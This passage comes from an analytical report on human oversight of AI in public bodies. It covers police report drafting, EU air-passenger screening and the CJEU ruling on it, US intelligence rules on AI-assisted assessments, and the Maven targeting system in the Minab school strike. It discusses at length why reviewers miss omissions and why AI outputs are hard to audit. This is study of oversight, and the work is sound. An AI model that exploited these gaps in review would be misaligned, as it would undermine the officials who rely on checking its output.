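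The argument is much stronger for omissions and framing. Suppose an officer needs 80 minutes to read a child-protection file and 20 minutes to summarise it. If a language model writes a summary of 20 statements, each with a page reference, the officer can check them all in 20 minutes, saving 80. But if the model left out a neighbour's report of a child screaming, those checks won't reveal it. To look for missing facts, the officer has to read the whole file, which reduces the saving to 20 minutes.

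The police could have officers read the whole file in one case out of ten. The average time would then be 26 minutes, and the force would learn how often the summaries leave out something important. Relins and Birks call it incoherent to expect both large productivity gains and meaningful oversight, but a force could get some productivity gain and some oversight this way. These spot checks could not protect a child whose file was among the other nine, so they make sense only where the force can tolerate missing some omissions.

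Framing is harder still, because two officers who have read the whole file may disagree about what matters most. In Birmingham, a reviewer could have corrected all eight inaccuracies and still had a report with too little about threats to the visiting fans. A person had prepared that report, though, and human authors also omit things. Narrow tools can have the same problem as general-purpose AI. Poland's job-centre software had a fixed set of outputs, but nobody had an independent measure of the right profile.

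Relins and Birks also point out that many agencies plan to review AI more carefully when the stakes are high, but staff may not know the stakes when they use it. This fits the Birmingham case, where the Copilot search on 5 September concerned background about a football club. Seven weeks later, the answer was in a report about whether to exclude the club's supporters from a match.

Relins and Birks recommend that the police use narrow tools where available, and pause the operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence of how it performs on particular police tasks. An independent regulator would decide when to lift the pause. They also argue that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions, which would be difficult during a pause. Police could gather some of this evidence by testing a model on closed cases that staff had already analysed,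 and comparing what the model and the staff each left out. Such a trial would not show how officers review the output when they are tired and have more reports to finish.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Police want these tools because officers spend much of their working time on paperwork. Relins and Birks accept that the gains could be dramatic, and that AI might also allow analysis that police rarely have the staff to do. They cite a British government review that estimated that fully digitising public services could save more than £45 billion a year. But that is a projection for the whole public sector, with AI as one of several sources of savings, and it does not show that any police force has saved time.

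EFF describes the results so far from Draft One as mixed. Some police agencies reported no real saving. Others were enthusiastic, although their own data showed that results varied within the same department.

If Draft One had saved ten minutes on each of the 3,000 reports in Palm Beach County, deputies would have gained 500 hours in about four months. But replaying the important parts of a recording and comparing them with the draft might also take about ten minutes, so the time saved could depend on whether officers make this check.

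Departments that measure only writing time will get their best results from officers who skip the review. A fairer trial would randomly assign reports to be written with or without the software and time the whole job, including later corrections by supervisors and prosecutors. Someone would also compare a sample of both kinds of report with the recordings. The trial would have to keep the first drafts so that the department could tell whether its fastest officers had changed anything before they signed.

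## Screening of air passengers in the European Union

Officers who screen air passengers have usually never met the people their software flags, whereas an officer who reviews a draft police report remembers the encounter. Nearly all passengers are innocent. In 2022 the EU's highest court let this screening continue on condition that officers review every flag. It also ruled out self-learning software, partly because officers might not understand why it had flagged someone.

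### From a booking to a flag

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with details such as the itinerary, payment method, luggage and travel agency. For every flight into or out of the EU, airlines must send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit. According to a European Commission review (2020), they do so 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives police more time to prepare than they get from the identity data airlines collect at check-in.

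The unit's software compares the records with databases of people and objects the authorities are looking for. It also applies preset criteria, which describe travel behaviour that investigators associate with terrorism or serious crime. National authorities gave the Commission examples such as booking through an agency that traffickers use, taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, or carrying luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. These criteria can identify people the police didn't already know about.

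*Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires a person to intervene twice before a flag can have serious consequences. An officer in the unit must review each flag individually before passing the passenger's details to the police or another authority. That authority then makes its own decision, and may not make one that significantly harms the passenger based only on the automated result.

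Some flags are much easier to check than others. If a passenger has the same name as a wanted man, an officer can compare their dates of birth. If a passenger is flagged for taking a roundabout route, the officer has no similar way to tell whether the purpose was to smuggle drugs or to visit a cousin. Even if customs officers search the passenger's bags and find nothing, the passenger might be a smuggler who was carrying nothing that day.

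### Ten targets among a million passengers

Suppose a million people fly, and ten of them are terrorists or serious criminals. Suppose also that the screening software flags 99% of those people and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real targets | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 999,990 other passengers | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, because so many passengers are innocent that even a 1% error rate produces a large number of false flags. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

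An officer who rejected all these flags without reading them would correct 10,000 errors and introduce only ten. She would look like an excellent reviewer by the simple error count used earlier for benefit claims, even though she would have let through everyone the system is meant to find.

If the officers are also 99% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, they would forward about 100 innocent people and nearly all of the ten targets. To do this well, they would need information beyond the booking, such as a passenger's travel history, because an unusual route that misled the software could easily mislead them too.

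### What the court decided

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

The court noted that individual review found at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. It took this from the Commission's review. Judging by the percentages in that review, "at least" is slightly too strong. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and officers passed on 0.04%, so they discarded 84% of the flags. In 2019 the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%, so officers discarded 81%, just under five in six.

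These percentages come from the officers' own verdicts, and nobody has established how often the officers were right. They look far better than one correct flag in 1,000 partly because the databases cover much more than terrorists. A flag can count as correct when the passenger is the person in the database, even if the police only want to know where that person lives.

With so many false flags, the court held, the system's suitability for fighting crime "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of human review. It therefore set requirements for that review:

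- **Clear criteria:** Officers need objective criteria for deciding whether a flag gives grounds for reasonable suspicion and whether the automated process discriminates. If a flag doesn't meet that standard, they may not pass it on.
- **Priority for the human verdict:** The police must take the officer's assessment into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's result.
- **Records:** The unit must document all the processing, including the human review, so that it can monitor itself and others can check that it acted lawfully.
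- **A way to challenge the result:** Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not show them the criteria at that stage. The judge must then be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. So must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.

These duties come from the directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so they don't depend on the AI Act, which excludes systems used only for national security.

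The court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The court added that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger. Individual review could then become pointless, and the passenger could lose the chance to challenge a discriminatory result.

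Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the court's ban as covering systems that can modify themselves. On that reading, the ban would not cover a model that engineers train on old bookings and then freeze, although an officer may be just as unable to see why that model flagged someone. The court's concern about opacity would apply to both kinds of system.

### Why review needs reasons and records

The ruling is a strong legal argument that a power to intervene depends on traceability. The software makes too many mistakes to justify acting on its flags alone, so the screening is lawful only if people weed out the mistaken flags. The officers need to know why the software flagged someone, and courts and regulators need to see how the officers responded. An agency therefore can't make an opaque system lawful by having someone approve its results. The Dutch officials could see which benefit applications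 had high risk scores but not what had raised the scores, so they could not have carried out the kind of review the CJEU requires.

An officer checking a database match can compare passport numbers without knowing how the software matched the names. Knowing the reasons for a flag matters much more when it is based on travel patterns, because an officer who doesn't know which behaviour looked suspicious can't look for an innocent explanation. The court also required the criteria to take account of circumstances that point towards innocence.

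The ruling does not require units to measure how well their officers review flags. A unit could write clear criteria and document every decision while its officers still dismissed flags on real targets or referred too many innocent people. In 2020, the European Commission also found that three countries had not correctly adopted the rules on what the logs must contain, and that another three had no rule on how long to keep them.

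### People the software never flags

Human review can remove false flags, but it cannot find people the software missed. If the software in the example caught only six of the ten targets, the other four would board without any officer looking at their records. The CJEU acknowledged that misses could make the system less suitable, but did not estimate how many there were. It held that the system was suitable despite the misses and the many false flags, because the screening had already identified some dangerous passengers.

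An agency could hardly measure how many targets it misses by checking a random sample of unflagged passengers. With four targets among about 990,000 people, officers would have to investigate roughly 250,000 people to find one, and they might not recognise that person as a criminal. A benefits office can learn far more from a sample of a few hundred decisions, because its errors are much more common.

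Planting invented bookings would again test only for methods somebody had already thought of. A better approach might be to check, whenever police catch a serious criminal by other means, whether the software had flagged that person's earlier flights.

Checking whom the software missed requires old records, and the court restricted how long authorities may keep them. The directive allowed five years, but authorities must now generally delete the data after six months unless they have found a connection to terrorism or serious crime, as *Spotlight CJEU* in the criminal-law journal eucrim explains. If police catch a smuggler a year after a flight, they may no longer be able to tell whether the software missed him. Longer retention would make the software's failures easier to study, but it would also require storing the travel history of millions of innocent people, which the court considered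 a serious intrusion.

### The governments' case

Governments argue that the screening finds people whom other methods would miss. In one of the Commission's examples, police used passenger data to arrest a man arriving from Asia who was wanted over the kidnapping of a 17-year-old. The navigation system in the car he had left at the airport led them to the victim's body. In another, the preset criteria flagged someone who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed the person's links to a violent extremist organisation.

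Successes like these are serious evidence that the system can work. But the authorities chose the examples, and these do not show how many innocent people the same criteria flagged. In several cases, police were looking for a known suspect or searching old records, so those cases provide little evidence of how well preset criteria find people unknown to the police.

Germany publishes more detail. According to the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), an answer to questions in parliament, the German unit processed data on about 177 million passengers that year, counting frequent flyers more than once. Database matches produced 242,427 cases for review, and pattern matches produced 4,615. Officers reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, or 41%, a much higher share than in the earlier EU figures. The government does not give a separate figure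 for pattern matches, which are the hardest to check, so outsiders can't tell what share of those officers passed on.

Officers at airports found and identified a wanted person in about 12,800 cases. In 1,556 of these, or one for every 114,000 passengers, the alert called for an arrest. Supporters could argue that the rate is bound to be low because so few passengers are wanted. A better measure of the benefit would be how many of these people the police would otherwise have missed, since passport checks might have caught some of them.

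We don't know the outcome of most of the cases that the German officers passed on. In 2025, 76,204 transfers concerned alerts for objects, such as stolen passports, and the government has not evaluated what happened next. This gap has led to conflicting accounts of the 2024 figures. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, claims in *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* that Germany flagged and searched more than 67,000 people that year without taking further action. But heise online's *BKA* (2025) reports that 67,059 transfers in 2024 concerned object searches, and that their results were not evaluated either. Without known outcomes, these transfers are not evidence that the flags were right or wrong.

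### Since the ruling

Governments have most openly resisted the court's limits on screening passengers on flights within the EU. A country may screen all of these flights only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The measure must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Without such a threat, the country must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there are grounds for it.

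In a note after the judgment, the Council presidency, which chairs meetings of EU governments, cited "strong operational reasons" to continue screening flights within the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. One reason may be that most travellers within the Schengen area pass no border check, so PNR screening is more likely to find people whom border guards would not. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reported that by November 2022, members of the European Parliament were worried that governments were trying to get round the ruling.

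In March 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, issued its second statement on the directive, giving the units further guidance on how to adapt (EDPB, 2025). According to Statewatch, the board found that most countries had taken no action to comply.

Germany has adopted the six-month limit, and its system automatically deleted about 586 million records in 2025. But at the end of that year, Germany was still screening every incoming route from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones. The German government says it chooses flights within the EU by assessing risk. Screening every incoming route, however, seems hard to reconcile with the court's conditions unless a terrorist threat justifies it.

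Two EU regulations adopted in December 2024 will require airlines to send identity data through a central router, which was still under construction in June 2026. This data could help officers rule out some mistaken identities, because booking details are unverified. New EU agreements on passenger data with Switzerland and Iceland took effect on 1 December 2026 (Nandkeolyar, 2026, *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*).

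According to Statewatch, governments have discussed collecting data on ferry, long-distance train and bus passengers, and using travel data for migration control. In December 2025, French legislators discussed a proposal to use passenger records against benefit fraud. Such use can cause serious harm when officials treat a booking as proof of a journey, as Britain's child benefit suspensions show.

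Screening more kinds of travel would also make the base-rate problem worse if serious criminals were rarer among the new passengers. Suppose a country started screening ten million train passengers, only ten of whom were serious criminals. At the same 99% accuracy, the software would flag about 100,000 more innocent people, and officers would have to review all of them to find those ten.

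## Intelligence assessments prepared with AI

Governments ask their intelligence services questions that direct observation cannot settle, such as whether a foreign army is about to attack. AI now helps draft the answers. American analysts already have to show their sources and explain their doubts, so their reviewers should have better records than most of the officials described so far. Those records still may not be enough for a reviewer to tell whether the conclusion is right.

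### From collection to a finished assessment

A defence minister may want to know whether a neighbouring country will attack within a month. The intelligence services collect what they can, such as satellite photos, intercepted calls and reports from officials they have recruited. In *ai and expertise*, Martin says decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making because they can't sit in on another government's meetings. Analysts compare the material and draft a judgement, which managers review and other agencies may comment on before it goes to the minister.

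The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, regulates this work through numbered directives. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to assess plausible alternative explanations. They must explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier assessments and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The directive also ties expressions of likelihood to percentages:

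| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence refers to the basis for a judgement and is separate from likelihood. An analyst might think an attack very likely but have low confidence because most of the evidence came from one untested source. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It has no numerical scale for confidence.

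Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, applies to the types of assessment each agency designates. Analysts must add an endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source, and should cite the most original version. They also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, possible deception or the supplier's motives. The police in Birmingham gave no such source for the invented football match.

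### What the AI directive adds

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), holds staff responsible for any analysis or decision they derive from AI. Staff must be able to challenge an AI finding and reject or replace it "when appropriate". Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and register each model in an inventory. They must also keep data traceable between a system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". The directive does not expressly require analysts to save their prompts or record why they accepted a finding.

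Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the information they receive. They can omit this notice to protect operations, sources or security. The threshold is vague, so an analyst who asked AI for possible explanations and then wrote every word herself might not think it had substantially influenced her.

Most of Directive 505 does not apply to free, publicly available AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public. The directive would therefore not require an analyst to label background research done with a free chatbot. A separate standard from December 2024 may partly fill this gap. According to Federal News Network, it prescribes how to cite generative AI in work with public and commercial data.

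The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, was labelling some products by June 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). It distinguishes between products that a machine distributed and images that a machine analysed. A general who sees the label knows to ask more questions but still has to check whether the machine was right.

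### The CIA's AI-written report

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) used stronger wording, describing the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it fully autonomous.

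These descriptions could mean different things. AI could write an entire report after an officer had chosen the question and the sources, and another officer could read it before release. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives the report's subject or states whether anyone checked it. The report could have been an assessment with its own judgements or a simpler summary of collected information. It was probably not the US government's first machine-made intelligence product, since NGA was distributing its own the year before.

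Ellis also announced plans for AI "co-workers". Semafor reports that these will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They will flag trends, help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", Defense One reported. But key judgements are an assessment's conclusions, and an analyst who edits one proposed by software may never consider those she would have reached from the evidence alone. Checking a draft against the standards seems a safer task for AI, at least for simple rules. Software can spot a missing endnote or a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. It is much harder to judge whether a draft's alternative explanation is serious, especially if the same software suggested it.

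### When the truth comes late or never

An agency can't tell whether an assessment was right until it learns what happened, which can take years. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British assessments described weapons of mass destruction in the country. Searchers got full access only after the invasion, and they never found the weapons. An official review by Lord Butler in 2004 concluded that several key judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them.

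A sound forecast can also fail to come true. Suppose an analyst correctly judges that each of 20 separate events is 70% likely. About 14 should happen, but by chance the number could easily be anywhere from 10 to 18. If each event were really only 55% likely, about 11 should happen, which is within the same range. The agency would need around 60 forecasts with known outcomes to tell these two cases apart fairly reliably. If AI had helped make the forecasts, the agency might have replaced the model by then.

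A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. If a minister moves troops to the border and the neighbouring country backs down, the warning may look like a false alarm even though it worked. Spanish police face the same difficulty when a woman they have protected comes to no harm.

Agencies could test AI on old questions whose answers they now know. The model's training data may include those answers, though, and a good score would then partly measure recall of that data. A fairer test would use events that happened after the model was trained or whose outcomes are still secret.

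Secrecy limits outside checks, because ODNI requires agencies to remove source information from assessments they intend to publish. Only readers with access to the classified version can follow the endnotes.

### Real sources and unsupported conclusions

Reviewers can check some parts of an AI draft without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a draft for the minister concludes that an attack is very likely, and its endnotes cite three reports that the neighbour's army has received orders to attack, one from a recruited official, one from an allied service and one based on an intercepted call. A reviewer can open each report and confirm that it exists and contains what the draft attributes to it, which would catch an invented source or a misquotation.

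It would not establish that the reports justify the conclusion. Suppose the analyst had put the chance of an attack at 20% before the reports arrived, because the neighbour often holds military exercises. Suppose also that each report is three times as probable if an attack is coming as it is if the army is only exercising. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 4, and each independent report triples them:

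- If the three reports are independent, the odds become 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. On ODNI's scale, an attack is "very likely".
- If all three repeat the boast of one colonel, they count as a single report. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43%, and an attack is "unlikely".

The endnotes could be equally accurate in both cases. To choose between the conclusions, someone has to judge where each report came from and how well an exercise would explain it. The rule to cite the most original source helps, but an allied service may refuse to reveal its informant. The reviewer might also dispute the factor of three, which is itself a judgement.

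A reader also can't tell from the endnotes whether the AI left out a fourth report, perhaps one showing that many officers had gone on leave. As with police summaries, someone has to search the original material to find an omission. And a source can be genuine but out of date, which is especially dangerous in a database of military targets.

### Why a saved prompt may not be enough

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recommends that the standards cover prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. This would help an investigator learn what an analyst asked, but the investigator might not be able to reproduce the answer.

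Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random from several probable continuations. Engineers can reduce or switch off this randomness, but tiny differences in how computers round numbers can still tip the choice between two nearly equal options. Everything that follows may then change. The output also depends on more than the prompt and the model:

- the developer's hidden instructions and the system's settings
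- earlier messages in the conversation
- documents the system retrieved, which someone may have edited or deleted since.

A company can also change a model without changing its name, a problem Yorke encountered when repeating the experiment on parliamentary questions. An agency that runs its own copy of a model has more control over this. It is safest to save the original output and the retrieved documents along with the prompt, so that nobody has to recreate them.

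If the software writes "very likely" both times an investigator runs the same analysis, she learns that it is consistent but not why it produced that answer. She can't rely on the software's own explanation either, as Relins and Birks point out. A better method is to remove one report at a time and run the analysis repeatedly without it. If the conclusion usually changes without the intercepted call, the call affected the output, though an analyst still has to judge whether it should have.

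The agency may not keep these records long enough for anyone to learn whether the judgement was right. ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of sources that change or disappear, such as web pages and chat transcripts, generally for at least a year. If an assessment has a stated time horizon, they must keep the record for at least that long or five years, whichever is shorter. The same minimums would apply to AI answers if they count as such sources.

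### How British officials read AI-enriched intelligence

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how senior British officials react to intelligence that comes partly from AI. Two parts of the UK intelligence system commissioned the research from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election threat, using invented results from an imaginary classification system.

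The officials examined these results much more critically than they normally examine other intelligence. They wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret, and were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than identify its cause. They would use its results to start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action without other evidence. Officials with technical knowledge dominated the discussion. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

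This caution is the opposite of automation bias, though officials may be more careful than usual when they know researchers are watching. The exercise was also small and involved no real decision. It took place before American agencies announced labels for AI-generated intelligence or the CIA described its AI co-workers, so officials may react differently now.

People in the interviews and focus groups generally thought that readers of a finished assessment would need little more than a statement that AI was used, because the analyst would already have accounted for the system's errors. Hughes and colleagues suggested combining a model's accuracy and past consistency into one confidence rating, which would inform the wording of the assessment. That could work for a classifier tested on thousands of known cases, but it is hard to see how an agency could calculate one for an AI-written argument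 about whether a particular country will attack.

Hughes and colleagues recommended formal accreditation of AI systems and guidance on when to tell readers about them. The United States has since adopted a disclosure rule in Directive 505. But once AI co-workers are in every CIA platform, a statement that AI was involved could apply to nearly every assessment, so readers would also need to know what the AI had done.

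Hughes and colleagues also expected officials to demand less assurance as they got used to AI. Demanding less would be reasonable if the systems had proved reliable, but people can become comfortable with software whose mistakes they have had no chance to discover.

### Marking AI's part and preserving dissent

The CIA's journal published more specific proposals in June 2026. Analysts would separate AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they had used. Agencies would keep audit logs and investigate cases in which AI-derived judgements had led to mistakes. They would also require alternative analysis and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. They would use several models so that analysts did not all move towards the same answer.

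The case for these measures is that AI can shape how an analyst frames the question, and so influence the analysis before anyone writes a conclusion. It may also favour mainstream interpretations. Junior analysts could lose some of the discussions with mentors through which they learn to form judgements.

Labelling the text that AI wrote would not fully reveal this influence. If the software lists three reasons why the neighbour might attack and none why it might not, the analyst could discard the list, write her own assessment and still spend most of it discussing an attack. Her agency would learn more about the software's influence if she recorded a short provisional judgement before using AI.

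Using several models is a limited safeguard because they may have learned from much of the same text and, like Yorke's eight set-ups, can agree on a wrong answer. An analyst who reads the evidence without seeing the AI draft might be a better source of dissent. If she reaches a different conclusion, the final assessment should include it, since the minister can't weigh an objection recorded only in an internal log.

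### The cost of slow review

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may receive machine-generated connections in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval. It proposes redesigning these procedures without losing rigour. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that US intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they don't change. CIA director John Ratcliffe has argued that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

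The objection is serious because a correct warning is useless if it arrives after the attack. If AI detects preparations 72 hours in advance and review takes 48 hours, the minister has one day to evacuate an embassy instead of three. ODNI's standards require analysts to deliver their work in time for readers to act on it.

But a fast answer can also do lasting damage. Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. A minister who reads that an attack is imminent may go on believing it after analysts have lowered their estimate of the risk. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson is concerned that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, even if they cause no immediate error.

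In a crisis, current rules let agencies issue an assessment before its source information is complete, provided they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. Agencies could treat AI warnings similarly, with the amount of review depending on what the reader might do. An unreviewed warning, clearly labelled, may be enough reason to prepare an evacuation, which the minister can call off. Before ordering an attack, the minister should have a reviewed assessment with independent evidence. The agency would also need a list of who received the first warning, so that it could send them any correction.

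## The Maven targeting system and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although an analyst had noticed seven years earlier that this was no longer true. American intelligence analysts must warn readers when a source may be out of date. The commanders who approved the strike reportedly did so despite receiving such warnings.

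### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes how a strike can pass through it:

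1. The platform combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search images and video for objects such as vehicles, and draw a yellow box around possible targets.
3. Analysts check the labels.
4. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
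5. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models let Maven's users query its data in plain English and summarise documents. At the start of the Iran war, the model was Anthropic's Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

In this process, an analyst checks whether the software has correctly labelled an object as a truck, and whoever orders the strike has to decide whether the truck is a lawful target, which a picture may not show.

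The military mostly selects naval bases and other fixed targets differently, former military officials told Reed Albergotti of Semafor. Intelligence staff choose these "deliberate" targets in advance, for a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

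CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and spent half an hour reviewing each one, they would need 25 hours.

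The number of strikes does not prove that anyone rushed, because staff can review fixed targets weeks or months ahead and Central Command has far more than 20 people. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that commanders had added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, which left much more to review.

### The morning of 28 February

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall appeared between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had its own website and was active on social media.

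The Associated Press reconstructed the strike from videos, satellite images and interviews (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). It happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., they phoned parents to pick up their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

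Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that missiles struck the compound three times. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room, and the second strike hit that room. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school itself.

The evidence strongly suggests that the United States struck the school. According to ProPublica, researchers authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault. The government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and President Trump said months later,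 "I don't think it was us."

Published death tolls range from 157 to 182. The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children and 26 staff, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN mission also counted 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public reported at least 165 deaths, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reported more than 170.

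Reports differ even on the death toll given by Iranian state media. The Associated Press reports it as 168 in all, but CNN reports it as 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. If the Airwars count is right, 168 is probably the total number of dead rather than the number of children.

### Who approved the strike and what they could see

Most of what is known about the approval comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has kept its inquiry secret. Members of Congress say an officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according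 to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

CNN's sources said that senior military commanders approved the strikes, but nobody has named the person who approved the strike on the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

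The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded the change at the site in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, and that the people developing targets did not know. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

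The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

CNN's reporting suggests that bad software does not fully excuse the commanders. According to three sources, the databases displayed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, and that analysts could not update everything in time.

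The table sets out which information reached the people who approved the strike, as far as these accounts go.

| Information | What it showed | Did it reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | An IRGC naval facility | Yes |
| Analyst's note from 2019 | The building had become a school | No |
| Warnings in the targeting platform | Intelligence on targets was badly out of date | Reportedly yes, and they bypassed them |
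| Satellite images | A wall, separate entrances and a play area | Unclear |
| The school's website | A working school | Analysts missed it or did not add it to the database |

According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the satellite images used were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the images would not fully explain the mistake. Someone may have looked at them only to confirm the position of a building that the database had already labelled military.

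US procedures also include "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way.

### Stale data, reliance on AI, or neglect

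Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said failed to notice the changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare images pixel by pixel and a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

This argument is partly persuasive, because staff had labelled the site as military long before Maven existed. But a computer-vision model would have helped only if someone had asked it to compare the images, and an AI internet search only if its result could change the target list. Albergotti also published this in March, months before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings, and the sources included former officials describing how targeting normally works.

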